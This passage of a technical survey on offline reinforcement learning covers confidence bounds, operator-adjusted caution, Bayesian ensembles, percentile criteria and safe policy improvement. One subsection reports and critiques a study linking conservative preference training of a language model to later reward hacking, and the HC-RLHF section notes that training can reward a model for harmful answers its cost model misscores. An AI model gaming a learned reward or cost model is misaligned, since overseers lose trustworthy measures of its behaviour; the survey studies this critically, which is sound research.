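| AEVL | 15.2 (interval unclear) | 57.2 (50.9–63.6) | 75.3 (68–79.5) |
| Fixed-CCVL | 56.2 (52.0–61.4) | 105.9 (102.3–109.9) | 64.7 (62.7–67.9) |
| CCVL | 59.1 (51.8–65.6) | 110.1 (101.2–117.4) | 77.8 (69.1–87.2) |

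The table corrects one apparent error in the original, which swaps the REM and CQL intervals on the 5 per cent sample, so that neither contains its method's score. The REM and CQL results come from *DR3* (2021), which introduced a regulariser that all five methods use here, and its table has the intervals the right way round. The original interval for AEVL on the 1 per cent sample, 53.0 to 60.8, cannot be right either, since the score is 15.2, but no other source gives the correct one.

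CCVL has the highest score on every dataset. On the 1 and 5 per cent samples, however, its interval contains those of CQL and Fixed-CCVL, so its lead of 2 to 4 points is not clear evidence of an improvement. On the first 10 per cent of experience, CCVL leads these two methods by 12 and 13 points, and the intervals do not overlap. But its interval there overlaps with those of REM and AEVL, which are 2 to 4 points behind.

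The comparison with CQL and REM has a further weakness. Hong and colleagues label all the scores as final performance, but *DR3* describes the same CQL and REM figures as averages over training. This mismatch could favour either side, because a method's final score can be above or below its average, depending on whether it steadily improves or deteriorates during training.

Fixed-CCVL does not share this problem, and it differs from CCVL mainly in not adapting the confidence level. CCVL has the higher mean return in 13 of 17 games on the 1 per cent sample and in 14 of 17 on each of the other two. Equally good methods would each lead in about half of the games, so this consistency is better evidence of a real improvement than the overall scores are. Some of CCVL's leads are tiny, and Fixed-CCVL is clearly ahead in a few games. On the first 10 per cent, CCVL has the lowest mean of all five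 methods in Ms. Pac-Man and Double Dunk.

The improvement may not come from adaptation. Fixed-CCVL tests only one level, chosen by a criterion that is only weakly related to return. Hong and colleagues do not report scores for other fixed levels, so a larger fixed δ might have done as well as adapting it. The pattern across datasets makes this plausible. On the first 10 per cent of experience, REM beats CQL, so less pessimism helps, and this is also where CCVL gains most over Fixed-CCVL. On the 1 per cent sample, where REM does very badly, CCVL stays close to CQL. CCVL could achieve both results without finding the right level for each game, because its training loop keeps a substantial penalty even at high δ.

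### Exploring with upper bounds

When training continues online, CCVL also uses its upper bounds. For the drawn δ, the policy keeps the actions whose lower bound is at least β times the highest lower bound in the state, then takes the one with the highest upper bound.

In the two-action log at δ = 0.05, the lower bounds are 0.539 for A and 0.413 for B. The upper bound is 0.661 for A and 1, the maximum possible reward, for B. With β = 0.7, an action's lower bound must be at least 0.377, so B is acceptable and the policy tries it. With β = 0.8, the threshold is 0.431, which B falls below, so the policy takes A. A smaller β allows more exploration.

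The rule works only with positive values. If the highest lower bound is −10 and β is 0.7, the threshold is −7, which no action reaches. This could happen in games such as Pong, where a player can lose points. Subtracting a fixed margin from the highest lower bound would avoid the problem.

The test used five games. Each method trained on the 1 per cent sample and then had 625,000 steps of online learning:

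| Game | REM | CQL | CCVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4.3 → 45.2 | 18.6 → 52.7 | 25.9 → 159.5 |
| Breakout | 1.2 → 204.2 | 2.8 → 193.7 | 2.7 → 202.7 |
| Pong | 36.4 → 113.4 | 100.0 → 111.6 | 105.2 → 117.9 |
| Seaquest | 13.9 → 51.2 | 24 → 60.7 | 30.9 → 77.8 |
| Qbert | 3.4 → 120.4 | 111.2 → 118.9 | 111.3 → 139.7 |

CCVL finishes first in four games, and its lead is by far the largest in Asterix. REM gains more points than CCVL in Breakout, Pong and Qbert, partly because it starts lower. CQL gains the least in every game, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the effect of conservatism on exploration. They give no intervals for these scores and do not run CCVL without the upper bounds, so the results cannot show how much the bounds contribute.

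None of the experiments tests whether the bounds hold with the stated probabilities. The gridworld would have suited such a test because Q* is easy to compute with only 64 cells. Hong and colleagues could have generated 1,000 logs, trained CCVL on each, and counted how many gave a value above Q* at δ = 0.05. If the bounds were valid, about 50 or fewer would. High game scores are evidence of a good policy, but they would be just as high if every δ were mislabeled.

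### A person at the controls

LION, the method of Swazinna and colleagues, leaves the adjustment of its caution setting λ to a person. During training, it maximises the discounted sum, along simulated trajectories, of

λ · predicted reward − (1 − λ) · squared distance from the existing policy's action,

where the predicted reward is the lowest among several learned models. An operator can change λ at any moment. Swazinna and colleagues recommend starting at λ = 0, checking that the system behaves as it did before, and then raising λ in small steps. If performance drops or the behaviour becomes too unfamiliar, the operator returns to the previous setting.

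The LION experiments used 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant, each with 100,000 interactions. The datasets came from good, mediocre and bad control policies with different amounts of random exploration. On 13 of them, the best λ matched or beat the best earlier method. This is an upper limit on what an operator could achieve, because the best λ was chosen after trying the whole range in the simulator. But as λ increased, return usually rose to a single peak and then fell, so an operator who adjusts λ gradually has a good chance of ending near the best setting.

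Swazinna and colleagues also simulated an operator who raises λ by 0.05 at a time and stops at the first drop in return. For comparison, the same operator searched among separately trained MOPO policies and among the settings of RvS, which trains a policy to aim for a requested return. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Logged policy and share of random actions | Final λ | LION | MOPO | RvS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
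| Bad, 40% | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 | −158.2 |
| Mediocre, 0% | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 | −86.6 |
| Good, 60% | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 | −61.9 |

The best stopping point differed greatly between datasets, which supports leaving the choice until deployment. LION has no failure probability, but operators can check its λ = 0 setting because it should reproduce the policy they already know, whereas no value of δ corresponds to a policy they know.

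### An automatic search over the same setting

An operator who supervises many systems cannot adjust each one by hand. *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023) therefore adds an automatic search, AutoLION, which tries different values of λ in the real environment and compares their returns. CCVL instead evaluates a setting by its Bellman errors, which measure how consistent the learned values are. Returns measure what the user wants but are known only after a trial, whereas Bellman errors are available at every step.

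They compared seven search strategies on 19 datasets, 16 from the industrial simulator and three from simulated robots. The cautious strategy from the LION paper, which stops at the first drop in return, rarely did worse than the existing policy but had the lowest final return of all seven. A slightly modified version continues until the return falls below that of the existing policy, then goes back to the best λ so far. It still almost never underperforms the existing policy, and its final return is close to the best. However, it is slow, and its result gets much worse when only a few trials are available.

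With few trials, the best strategy was to spread all the test values over the range in advance. Differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and modifies the best candidates, had the smallest average loss relative to the best λ during the search. These strategies test high values of λ early, so they underperform the existing policy more often. The right choice depends on whether a bad trial or a long search does more harm. A plant operator who cannot accept any drop in output would choose the gradual search, although even that search stops only after a drop.

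### Offline caution and later reward hacking

Changing the caution of a finished policy assumes that strong caution during training has done no lasting harm. Ni and colleagues argue that it can do such harm, because actions to which offline training gives almost no probability are hard to recover later. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report another possible harm in *Pessimism's Paradox*. In their language-model experiment, more conservative offline training was followed by more reward hacking, meaning that later training raised the score from a learned reward model without a matching improvement in the real task.

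The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using direct preference optimisation. The method's coefficient β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. β has no failure probability attached, so it is not a confidence level, and the researchers tested only three values of it. They then trained each of the three resulting models online on mathematics problems, using rewards from three smaller models, while separately measuring the share of correct answers.

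Their damage score adds up the gap between the learned reward and the true accuracy, each relative to its starting value, over the periods when the learned reward is higher. The score was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. Three scores would increase with β by chance one time in six, so the ordering alone is weak evidence.

The cause is also hard to identify because the models differed in both the offline and online stages. Online training had its own penalty for departing from the offline model, and that penalty also increased with β. The gap was negative most of the time, so the true accuracy was usually ahead of the learned reward, and the damage score ignores these periods. At the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, a sign that dividing by a starting value near zero made the measure unstable.

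The entropy measurements do not support Sahoo and colleagues' suggestion that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied and so leaves online training fewer ways to improve. The three models had almost the same entropy before online training, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative model gained entropy afterwards. Their mathematical argument does not support the suggestion either, because its last step shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of what they set out to prove. The experiment is a reason to test how offline caution affects later training, but it does not establish that more caution causes more reward hacking.

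## Averaging over possible environments instead of bounding the value

CCVL's adaptive rule changes how cautious a policy is, but the policy still acts on a lower bound at every step. Bayesian offline learning drops the bound. The learner starts with a prior distribution over possible environments, uses the log to turn it into a posterior, and looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ return of π in M ],

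where E averages over environments M from the posterior. An action that the log seldom contains is good in some of these environments and bad in others. The objective has no penalty for such an action, and a policy may try it, observe the result and change course.

### Why the best policy needs a memory

In a known Markov decision process, an optimal policy needs only the current state. Ghosh and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the log is consistent with several environments. Maximising the average return over the posterior is equivalent to maximising return in a process that draws an environment from the posterior at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The policy observes the states but not which environment was drawn, so this process is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. They call it an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part reflects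 the learner's uncertainty, while the real environment is fully observable.

Earlier transitions are evidence about the hidden environment, so the best policy generally depends on them. It needs only the current state and a belief, which records how much more or less likely each environment has become since the episode began.

Their proof that memory can matter a great deal uses a corridor with n positions on either side of the start. Every step gives a reward of −1, and the exit is equally likely to be at either end. A policy with memory can walk to one end and turn back if it finds no exit, which takes n or 3n steps, or 2n on average. A policy without memory must use the same action probabilities every time it reaches a given position, so it can cover both ends only by choosing directions at random, which takes at least about n²/2 steps. With n = 100, the policy without memory needs about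 5,000 steps instead of 200. More pessimism would not help, because both ends look equally good.

### Stuck in front of a locked door

In another example, an agent has 50 steps to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A photograph of an aeroplane, car, ship or truck shows which one, and the photograph changes every episode. A learner that has seen a limited number of photographs will misread some new ones. A deterministic policy without memory then walks to a locked door, fails to open it, and keeps pushing it until time runs out, because its state is the same after each attempt.

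A cautious policy can get stuck even earlier. Suppose two value functions disagree about a photograph. One values moving right at 1 and moving up at 0, the other values moving right at 0 and moving up at 1, and both value standing still at 0.4. The mean minus one standard deviation is 0 for each move and 0.4 for standing still, so the policy stands still and never reaches a door. Ghosh and colleagues observed this behaviour in their experiments, where the cautious ensemble did worse than a single member.

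### APE-V

APE-V, the method Ghosh and colleagues propose, represents the posterior by an ensemble of value functions, one for each hypothesis about the environment. The belief is a list of weights, one per member, and both the value functions and the policy take it as an input. Training draws beliefs at random, and for each one the policy learns to maximise the weighted average of the members' values. The Bellman targets use the belief updated after the transition, so the values include the benefit of learning about the environment.

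During use, APE-V starts with equal weights. After each transition it lowers the weights of members with large squared Bellman errors, using the exponential rule that CCVL borrowed. This rule can be a poor substitute for a likelihood. Suppose that every step gives a reward of −1, that γ = 0.98, and that the agent pushes a locked door. Member 1 wrongly predicts that the push will end the episode, while member 2 correctly predicts that the agent will stay put. An exact Bayesian update would rule out member 1 immediately. If we ignore the effect of the belief on the values, member 1 has an error of −1 − (−1 − 0.98) = 0.98 and member 2 has none. The weights therefore move only from 50 and 50 per cent to 28 and 72. If the only reward were 1 at the exit, member 1's error would be 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, and the weights would hardly move, because member 1 makes the same prediction of success for the next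 push.

With five ensemble members, APE-V had the highest success rate in the locked-doors task and could often find the exit when only one member read the photograph correctly. Reweighting an ordinary ensemble during use also helped, though less. The policy trained with beliefs saved steps by trying nearby doors first instead of going strictly by probability.

The next test used mazes that the program saw from above. The log contained every move from every position in the training mazes, so all the uncertainty came from the new mazes in the test. The success rates on new mazes, averaged over four training runs, were:

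| Method | 200 training mazes | 1,000 training mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Single value function | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Cautious ensemble | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| APE-V | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The lead of 0.04 with 1,000 mazes is no larger than the margin of error that Ghosh and colleagues give for APE-V, so the result with 200 mazes is the better evidence. That result fits the theory, since training on fewer mazes leaves more uncertainty for the policy to resolve.

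The gains were small on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets that includes the simulated robots from earlier comparisons. On five datasets from mediocre policies or from an online learner's past experience, APE-V averaged 81.1 and SAC-N, the ensemble-minimum method, averaged 80.0. On three datasets with expert demonstrations, APE-V scored 1 to 6 points lower. Ghosh and colleagues explain that these logs seldom leave several clearly different hypotheses. The D4RL version also still uses pessimism. Each of its members is a SAC-N agent that takes the minimum over a different number of networks, so the belief partly determines the degree of caution, as in CCVL.

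### An arm that nobody tried

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, remove the penalties. They introduce their method, NEUBAY, with a problem that has one state and two actions, or arms. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the log contains only arm 0. The models in an ensemble trained on this log make similar predictions for arm 0, but their predictions for arm 1 differ roughly ten times as much. A learner with a large enough penalty always takes arm 0. The Bayesian policy tries arm 1 for a while and then settles on the arm that seems better.

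Suppose the policy has 100 pulls, spends 10 of them on arm 1 and then identifies the better arm correctly. The trial lowers the expected total from 50 to 47 if arm 1 pays with probability 0.2, but raises it to 80 if arm 1 pays with probability 0.8. The benefit depends on having many pulls left. With a single pull, the policy has no later chance to use what it learns, so the Bayesian policy takes the arm with the higher posterior mean.

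Without a penalty, the learner needs another way to limit overestimated values. NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment and simulates long trajectories, using one model for each. It estimates the value of the first action as the sum of H discounted simulated rewards plus γ^H times the learned value of the last state. With γ = 0.99, 95 per cent of an error in that last value remains after 5 steps, but only 8 per cent after 256. However, errors in the simulated states accumulate over long trajectories, so NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. It uses this difference to limit its reliance on the models instead of subtracting it from the reward. The policy also uses a recurrent network as memory.

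Simulations commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps, while most earlier methods used 1 to 20. When Ni and colleagues made NEUBAY stop each simulation once disagreement reached the 90th percentile of its level in the log, simulations became much shorter, estimated values became far too high, and the average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

### Where penalties still help

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty on disagreement to NEUBAY and varied its strength λ:

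| Benchmark | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The comparison favours λ = 0 because the other settings are those that worked best without a penalty. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On hopper-medium, a log from a single mediocre policy, the score rises from 54.2 to 105.8 at λ = 0.2. Without this dataset, the locomotion average would be 82.5 at λ = 0 and 78.1 at λ = 0.2. Hopper-random improves from 24.5 to 48.2 at λ = 0.04, and a pen-turning task with human demonstrations improves from 20.8 to 35.9 at λ = 1. Picking the best of the five strengths for each locomotion dataset would raise the average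 from 80.1 to 86.8. This overstates what a user could achieve, because the strengths are picked after the scores are known, but it suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the log, even for a method designed to work without any.

NEUBAY does best relative to other methods on the kinds of dataset where the theory predicts it should. Ni and colleagues place it among the best on 10 of 18 datasets with poor behaviour or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage. It averages 80.1 on locomotion, below the best conservative method's 83.6, and 28.8 on six AntMaze datasets, against 64.9.

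These scores are weak evidence about adaptation itself. A version without memory averages 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, which is lower than the full method only because of one dataset, and it scores slightly higher than the full method on NeoRL. There is much stronger evidence that memory matters in some tasks from the four AntMaze datasets in the table, where the policy has to learn about the maze as it goes and removing the memory cuts the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

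All the main results also depend on information that an offline user lacks. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose a learning rate and the share of real data in training by running the finished policies in the true environment. Many competing methods are tuned the same way, so the comparison may be fair, but the scores do not show what someone with only logged data could achieve.

### Adaptive policy priors

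In a later position paper, Ni and colleagues extend the argument beyond Bayesian methods. They hold that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should produce an adaptive policy prior, a starting policy that can still improve. Such a policy needs memory, some tendency to explore, and the ability to correct its mistakes. They argue that later training can't easily add these because online learning explores slowly when it starts from a narrow policy. They also point to evidence from language models suggesting that online learning often just reweights what the policy already does.

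The paper also addresses two opposing views. Some put caution first because offline value estimates are prone to overestimation and because even a first mistake can be unacceptable where safety matters. Others want offline training to provide only a stable start and would leave adaptation to online learning. Ni and colleagues reply that long simulations can also control overestimation, and that an adaptive policy can still be moderately cautious. They agree that leaving adaptation to online learning is reasonable where interaction is plentiful.

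The answer to the overestimation objection rests mainly on NEUBAY, which performs worst on narrow logs, where conservative methods are strongest. The safety objection is harder to answer with average returns. Ten bad pulls out of 100 reduce the total return only slightly in the bandit, but a single bad trial may injure a patient, and the average will reflect that injury only if the reward does. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many decisions remain and how much harm a failed trial does. Existing benchmarks rarely test whether a policy improves with use, so Ni and colleagues propose ones that add up returns over several episodes, which would at least address the number of remaining decisions.

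### Percentile optimisation

A compromise between the average and the worst case is to ask how well a policy does in most of the plausible environments. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed choosing the policy π and the number y that make y as large as possible while satisfying

P( return of π in M ≥ y | log ) ≥ 1 − δ.

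The probability refers to the posterior over environments M, and y is the δ-quantile of the policy's expected return.

Suppose there are ten equally likely environments. Policy 1 earns 0.5 in all of them, while policy 2 earns 1 in eight and 0 in two. At δ = 0.1, policy 1 is better, with a quantile of 0.5 against 0. From δ = 0.2 upwards, policy 2 is better, with a quantile of 1. Policy 2 also has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.5. At δ = 0.2, however, policy 2 would keep its quantile of 1 even if it earned −100 in the two bad environments, because the quantile does not depend on how low the values there are.

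In the two-action log, if every reward is 0 or 1 and the prior is flat, the posterior means are 0.60 for A and 0.75 for B, so a learner who averages over environments chooses B. At δ = 0.05, the posterior quantiles are 0.559 for A and 0.530 for B, so a learner who compares quantiles chooses A. That choice switches to B at δ ≈ 0.08, whereas with Hoeffding's bounds it switched at 0.32.

Finding the best policy is much harder when decisions are sequential. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that the problem is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist, but that it becomes tractable when only the rewards are uncertain and have a Gaussian prior. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) applies the percentile criterion to fixed datasets and notes that if the guaranteed return is too low, the people responsible can collect more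 data or choose another strategy before deployment.

The usual approximation builds a set that contains the true transition probabilities with high posterior probability, then maximises the return in the worst environment in the set. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) used nested sets, one for each of several confidence levels, an early approach similar to indexing values by δ.

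Such sets can be much larger than necessary. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a single uncertain step. Two outcomes give a reward of 0.25 and a rare third gives −1, with a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior over their probabilities. At δ = 0.2, the worst-case return in the set is 0.025. The paper reports a quantile of 0.17 for the return itself, and an exact calculation gives 0.153. The set has to contain all three probabilities at once, although the return depends only on the probability of the third outcome.

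Lobo and colleagues put the quantile into the Bellman backup. For each action, they average r + γV̂(s′) under each plausible set of transition probabilities and take a low quantile of these averages. They then choose the action with the highest quantile.

In pessimistic value iteration, the policy guarantee was hard to obtain because V̂ and the estimated backup came from the same random log. A Bayesian analysis avoids this dependence by treating the log as given and only the environment as uncertain, so V̂ is a fixed function. If each backup uses the quantile at level δ/S, where S is the number of states, then with posterior probability at least 1 − δ none of the S backups along the learned policy is too high. By the usual induction, the policy's return is then at least V̂ in every state.

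The deduction can be much smaller with this approach. In the ten-state example with 400 transitions per pair and a standard deviation of 1 for r + γV̂(s′), a normal approximation to the posterior gives a deduction of 2.58/20 ≈ 0.13 per step at δ = 0.05, or 1.3 in total. The Bernstein widths deducted 5.7 and covered only Q*. However, the smaller deduction is reliable only to the extent that the posterior is accurate.

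### A blend of the worst models

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) applies a related idea to neural networks. In an ensemble of N models, the k-th lowest return is roughly the k/N quantile, but using it alone ignores the other models. The paper's method, PhyB, takes the k models with the lowest next-state values at each state-action pair and averages those values with weights proportional to exp(−value/λ), so that lower values count for more.

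With values of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, k = 3 and λ = 2, the three lowest values get weights of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the result is 2.9. For comparison, the minimum is 2, the third-lowest value is 5 and the plain average is 5.4. Lin and colleagues prove that increasing k makes the method less pessimistic and increasing N makes it more pessimistic. Neither k nor N corresponds to a quantile of the policy's whole return, because the method selects values separately at every step.

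Lin and colleagues also state that the result is a strict lower bound on the true return if the ensemble is certain to contain the true environment, but this does not follow. In the example, the model with the value of 2 could be the true one, and 2.9 would then be too high. Their theorem allows for an excess of up to λγ · ln(k)/(1 − γ) on average, which vanishes only if k = 1 or λ shrinks to zero. A finite set of trained networks is also unlikely to contain the true environment exactly.

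### What a posterior quantile promises

A posterior quantile of 0.6 at δ = 0.05 means that, given the prior and this log, the policy's return is at least 0.6 with probability 95 per cent. If environments came from the prior and each produced a log, such quantiles would be too high about 5 per cent of the time, averaged over environments. A lower confidence bound must be too high on no more than 5 per cent of repeated logs in every environment, which is a stricter requirement.

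The untried arm shows how much these guarantees can differ. With a flat prior on its success probability, the posterior equals the prior and the 5 per cent quantile is 0.05, whatever the log contains about the other arm. This quantile is too high in every log if the arm's true success probability is 0.02, and in none if it is 0.5. The failure rate averages 5 per cent over the prior, but in each environment it is either 0 or 100 per cent.

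With enough data, the two kinds of bound usually agree. For action A in the two-action log, with 400 trials, the posterior quantile at δ = 0.05 is 0.559 and the exact binomial bound is 0.558. For action B, with only 10 trials, they are 0.53 and 0.49. In general, the posterior approaches the sampling distribution of the best-fitting parameters as data accumulate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). To apply this theorem, Lobo and colleagues assume that the influence of the prior fades and that the log eventually contains every state and action infinitely often. Offline logs often have too little data on exactly the actions that call for caution, and for those actions the quantile mostly reflects the prior.

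With neural networks, even the prior is hard to state. APE-V, NEUBAY and PhyB use ensembles in place of a posterior, and the spread of an ensemble depends on design choices as well as data. A policy that does well in 95 of 100 trained models therefore has a 95 per cent chance of doing well in the real environment only if those models represent the uncertainty correctly.

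## Deciding whether a new policy may replace the old one

A hospital or factory that considers a learned policy usually has a policy in use already, and needs to know whether the new one would do at least as well. Safe policy improvement turns this into a requirement on an algorithm that receives a log and a baseline policy π_b and returns a policy π:

P( value of π ≥ value of π_b − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

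The probability is over repeated draws of the logged data. The margin ζ is the loss in return that the user will tolerate. An algorithm that always returns π_b meets the requirement even with ζ = 0, so a useful algorithm must also find real improvements often. "Safe" here is relative to the baseline, so if the baseline injures one patient in a hundred, a policy that injures just as many can still count as safe.

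### Which bounds to compare

CCVL's learned values are not enough to decide whether a new policy may replace the current one. Even when valid, they are lower bounds on Q*, and the policy that acts on them can earn far less than those values, as in the earlier two-state example. A policy with a learned starting value of 0.70 may therefore earn less than a current policy that earns 0.60.

The decision requires comparing a lower bound on the new policy's value with the value of the old policy. A hospital that has followed its old policy for years may know that policy's value almost exactly. Otherwise, it can use an upper bound on that value. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) takes this second approach in SEA, an algorithm for search engines and similar systems. SEA replaces the old policy only when the new policy's lower bound is at least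 as high as the old policy's upper bound. Each bound fails with probability at most δ, so a single check lets a worse policy through with probability at most 2δ. The proof assumes that the new policy is fixed, although SEA trains it on the same log that it uses for the check. The proof also covers only a single check, whereas SEA repeats the check after every interaction and so has many chances to accept a worse policy.

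Bounding the difference between the two policies' values directly can require far less data than bounding each value separately. Suppose a trial assigned one of two treatments to each of 10,000 patients by coin toss. The baseline policy gives everyone the old treatment, and half of them recover. The new policy gives a tenth of the patients the new treatment, which raises their recovery rate from 50 to 70 per cent, so its value is 0.52. Importance weighting estimates each value with a standard error of about 0.009. With a normal approximation and δ = 0.025 for each bound, the new policy's lower bound is typically 0.503 and the baseline's upper bound 0.517. The new policy fails the test because its lower bound is below the baseline's upper bound.

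Both policies treat nine tenths of the patients alike, and for these patients the difference between the two weighted outcomes is zero. The average difference therefore has a standard error of only 0.005, and its lower bound at δ = 0.05 is typically 0.012, so the new policy passes. A typical trial would need about 29,000 patients for the new policy to pass using separate bounds, compared with about 1,600 using a direct bound on the difference.

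*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) applies the same idea to a set of plausible environments. Suppose there are two environments, and the baseline earns 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, while the new policy earns 0.3 and 0.9. The new policy is better by 0.1 in both, even though its worst result is far below the baseline's best. The paper looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline and proves that finding it is NP-hard.

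### Choosing on one part of the log and testing on the other

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, separates the search for a policy from the decision to use it:

1. Split the log into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train policies and choose one candidate.
3. Use the second part to compute a lower bound on the candidate's value at the chosen δ.
4. Return the candidate if its bound reaches the baseline's value, and otherwise return the baseline.

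The candidate does not depend on the second part of the data, so the bounds for one given policy apply to it however the first part was used, whether for CQL, an ensemble or CCVL at any δ. Bad training makes the candidate fail the test more often, but it cannot raise the probability of accepting a worse policy above the test's δ.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm safe if its guarantee holds however the user tunes it, and semi-safe if the guarantee also needs a false but reasonable assumption. Concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's give safe algorithms, while Student's t and the bootstrap give semi-safe ones. The paper also describes how to use the first part of the log to predict the lower bound that a policy would get from a test set of a given size. A learner can use this prediction to choose a candidate that is likely to pass.

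The protection weakens if the user tests many candidates. Suppose 20 candidates are all slightly worse than the baseline, and each passes an exact test at δ = 0.05 with probability 0.05. If the tests are independent, at least one candidate passes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Stopping at the first success does not reduce this risk, because the user still adopts a worse policy whenever any candidate would have passed. Testing each candidate at 0.05/20 = 0.0025 lowers the probability to 0.049. The union bound keeps it at or below 0.05 even when the tests share data and are not independent. With Hoeffding's inequality, this correction doubles the data needed for a bound of the same width, because ln(20/0.05) is twice ln(1/0.05).

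Even when a test is correct at δ = 0.05, more than 5 per cent of the policies that pass it may be worse than the baseline. Suppose that 100 hospitals each test one candidate policy at this level. Eighty candidates are slightly worse than the baseline and pass 5 per cent of the time, and 20 are better and pass half the time. On average, 4 worse policies and 10 better ones pass, so about 29 per cent of the replacements are mistakes.

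### Seldonian algorithms

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) extends this approach to other kinds of undesirable behaviour. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm must satisfy

P( g(solution) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case in which g is the baseline's value minus the new policy's value. Another g could measure the gap in error rates between two groups of people. With several constraints, the algorithm can divide δ among them. When it cannot show that a solution is acceptable, it returns "No Solution Found".

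*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that users of Seldonian algorithms state the limit they want instead of tuning an abstract penalty coefficient. It also notes that these algorithms can certify the solutions they return but cannot regulate a policy someone else has trained.

### Bounding a learned cost in language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian approach to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce answers that score well on a second model, which has learned to predict human preferences. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, scores helpfulness with a reward model and harmfulness with a separate cost model.

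HC-RLHF splits a set of prompts into two parts. It trains the language model on the first part to earn a high reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold. The trained model then answers the prompts in the second part, and a cost model scores the answers. If a Student's t upper bound on the average cost is low enough, HC-RLHF returns the trained model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". Because the new model answers the test prompts, the test needs no importance weights and avoids the coverage problems of a hospital log.

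The test bounds the average output of the learned cost model, which can differ from actual harm. The cost model may give low scores to harmful answers, and training rewards the language model for finding such answers if they also seem helpful. Using more test prompts would make the estimate of the average output more precise but would not correct the cost model's errors.

The zero point of the cost is also arbitrary. The cost model learns from pairs of answers, and the modeled probability that people judge one answer more harmful depends only on the difference between the two costs. Adding 5 to every cost would therefore fit the comparisons equally well, but it could turn a pass into a failure. The earlier method Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so its threshold needs some other justification.

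A low average cost can hide rare but serious failures. For example, if 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49. Chittepu and colleagues report that, in experiments with three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, HC-RLHF produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. The guarantee covers only the learned cost.

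### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

In problems with many steps, a test on held-out trajectories usually relies on importance sampling and so suffers from the curse of horizon. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) avoids this by limiting where the new policy may differ from the old one. Its method, SPIBB, estimates the environment from the log and finds the best policy that keeps the old policy's action probability for every state-action pair with fewer than N logged samples.

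Suppose the baseline in some state takes action A 60 per cent of the time, B 2 per cent and C 38 per cent, and only B has too few samples. SPIBB keeps B at 2 per cent, however high or low its average reward looks, and gives the other 98 per cent to A or C, whichever has the higher estimated value. A variant may lower B's probability but not raise it. It has no proof of safety, although it was safer than the original in most of the experiments.

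Where data are scarce, SPIBB follows the baseline, whereas pessimistic value iteration avoids rarely tried actions. In a 5 × 5 gridworld, a worst-case method learned to stay near the centre, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. SPIBB cannot fail this way in poorly covered states, because it follows the baseline there.

For a loss of at most ζ, the theory requires a threshold of

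N = 32 · V_max² / ( ζ²(1 − γ)² ) · ln( 2SA · 2^S / δ ),

where V_max is the largest possible absolute value of the return. The factor 2^S arises because the proof needs accurate estimated probabilities for every subset of next states. In the ten-state example, with 2 actions, γ = 0.9, values up to 10, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 1, the formula gives about 4.4 million samples for each pair on which the policy may change. Raising δ to 0.5 only reduces this to 3.6 million. With the 400 samples per pair of that example, the guaranteed margin would be about 104 on a scale of 10.

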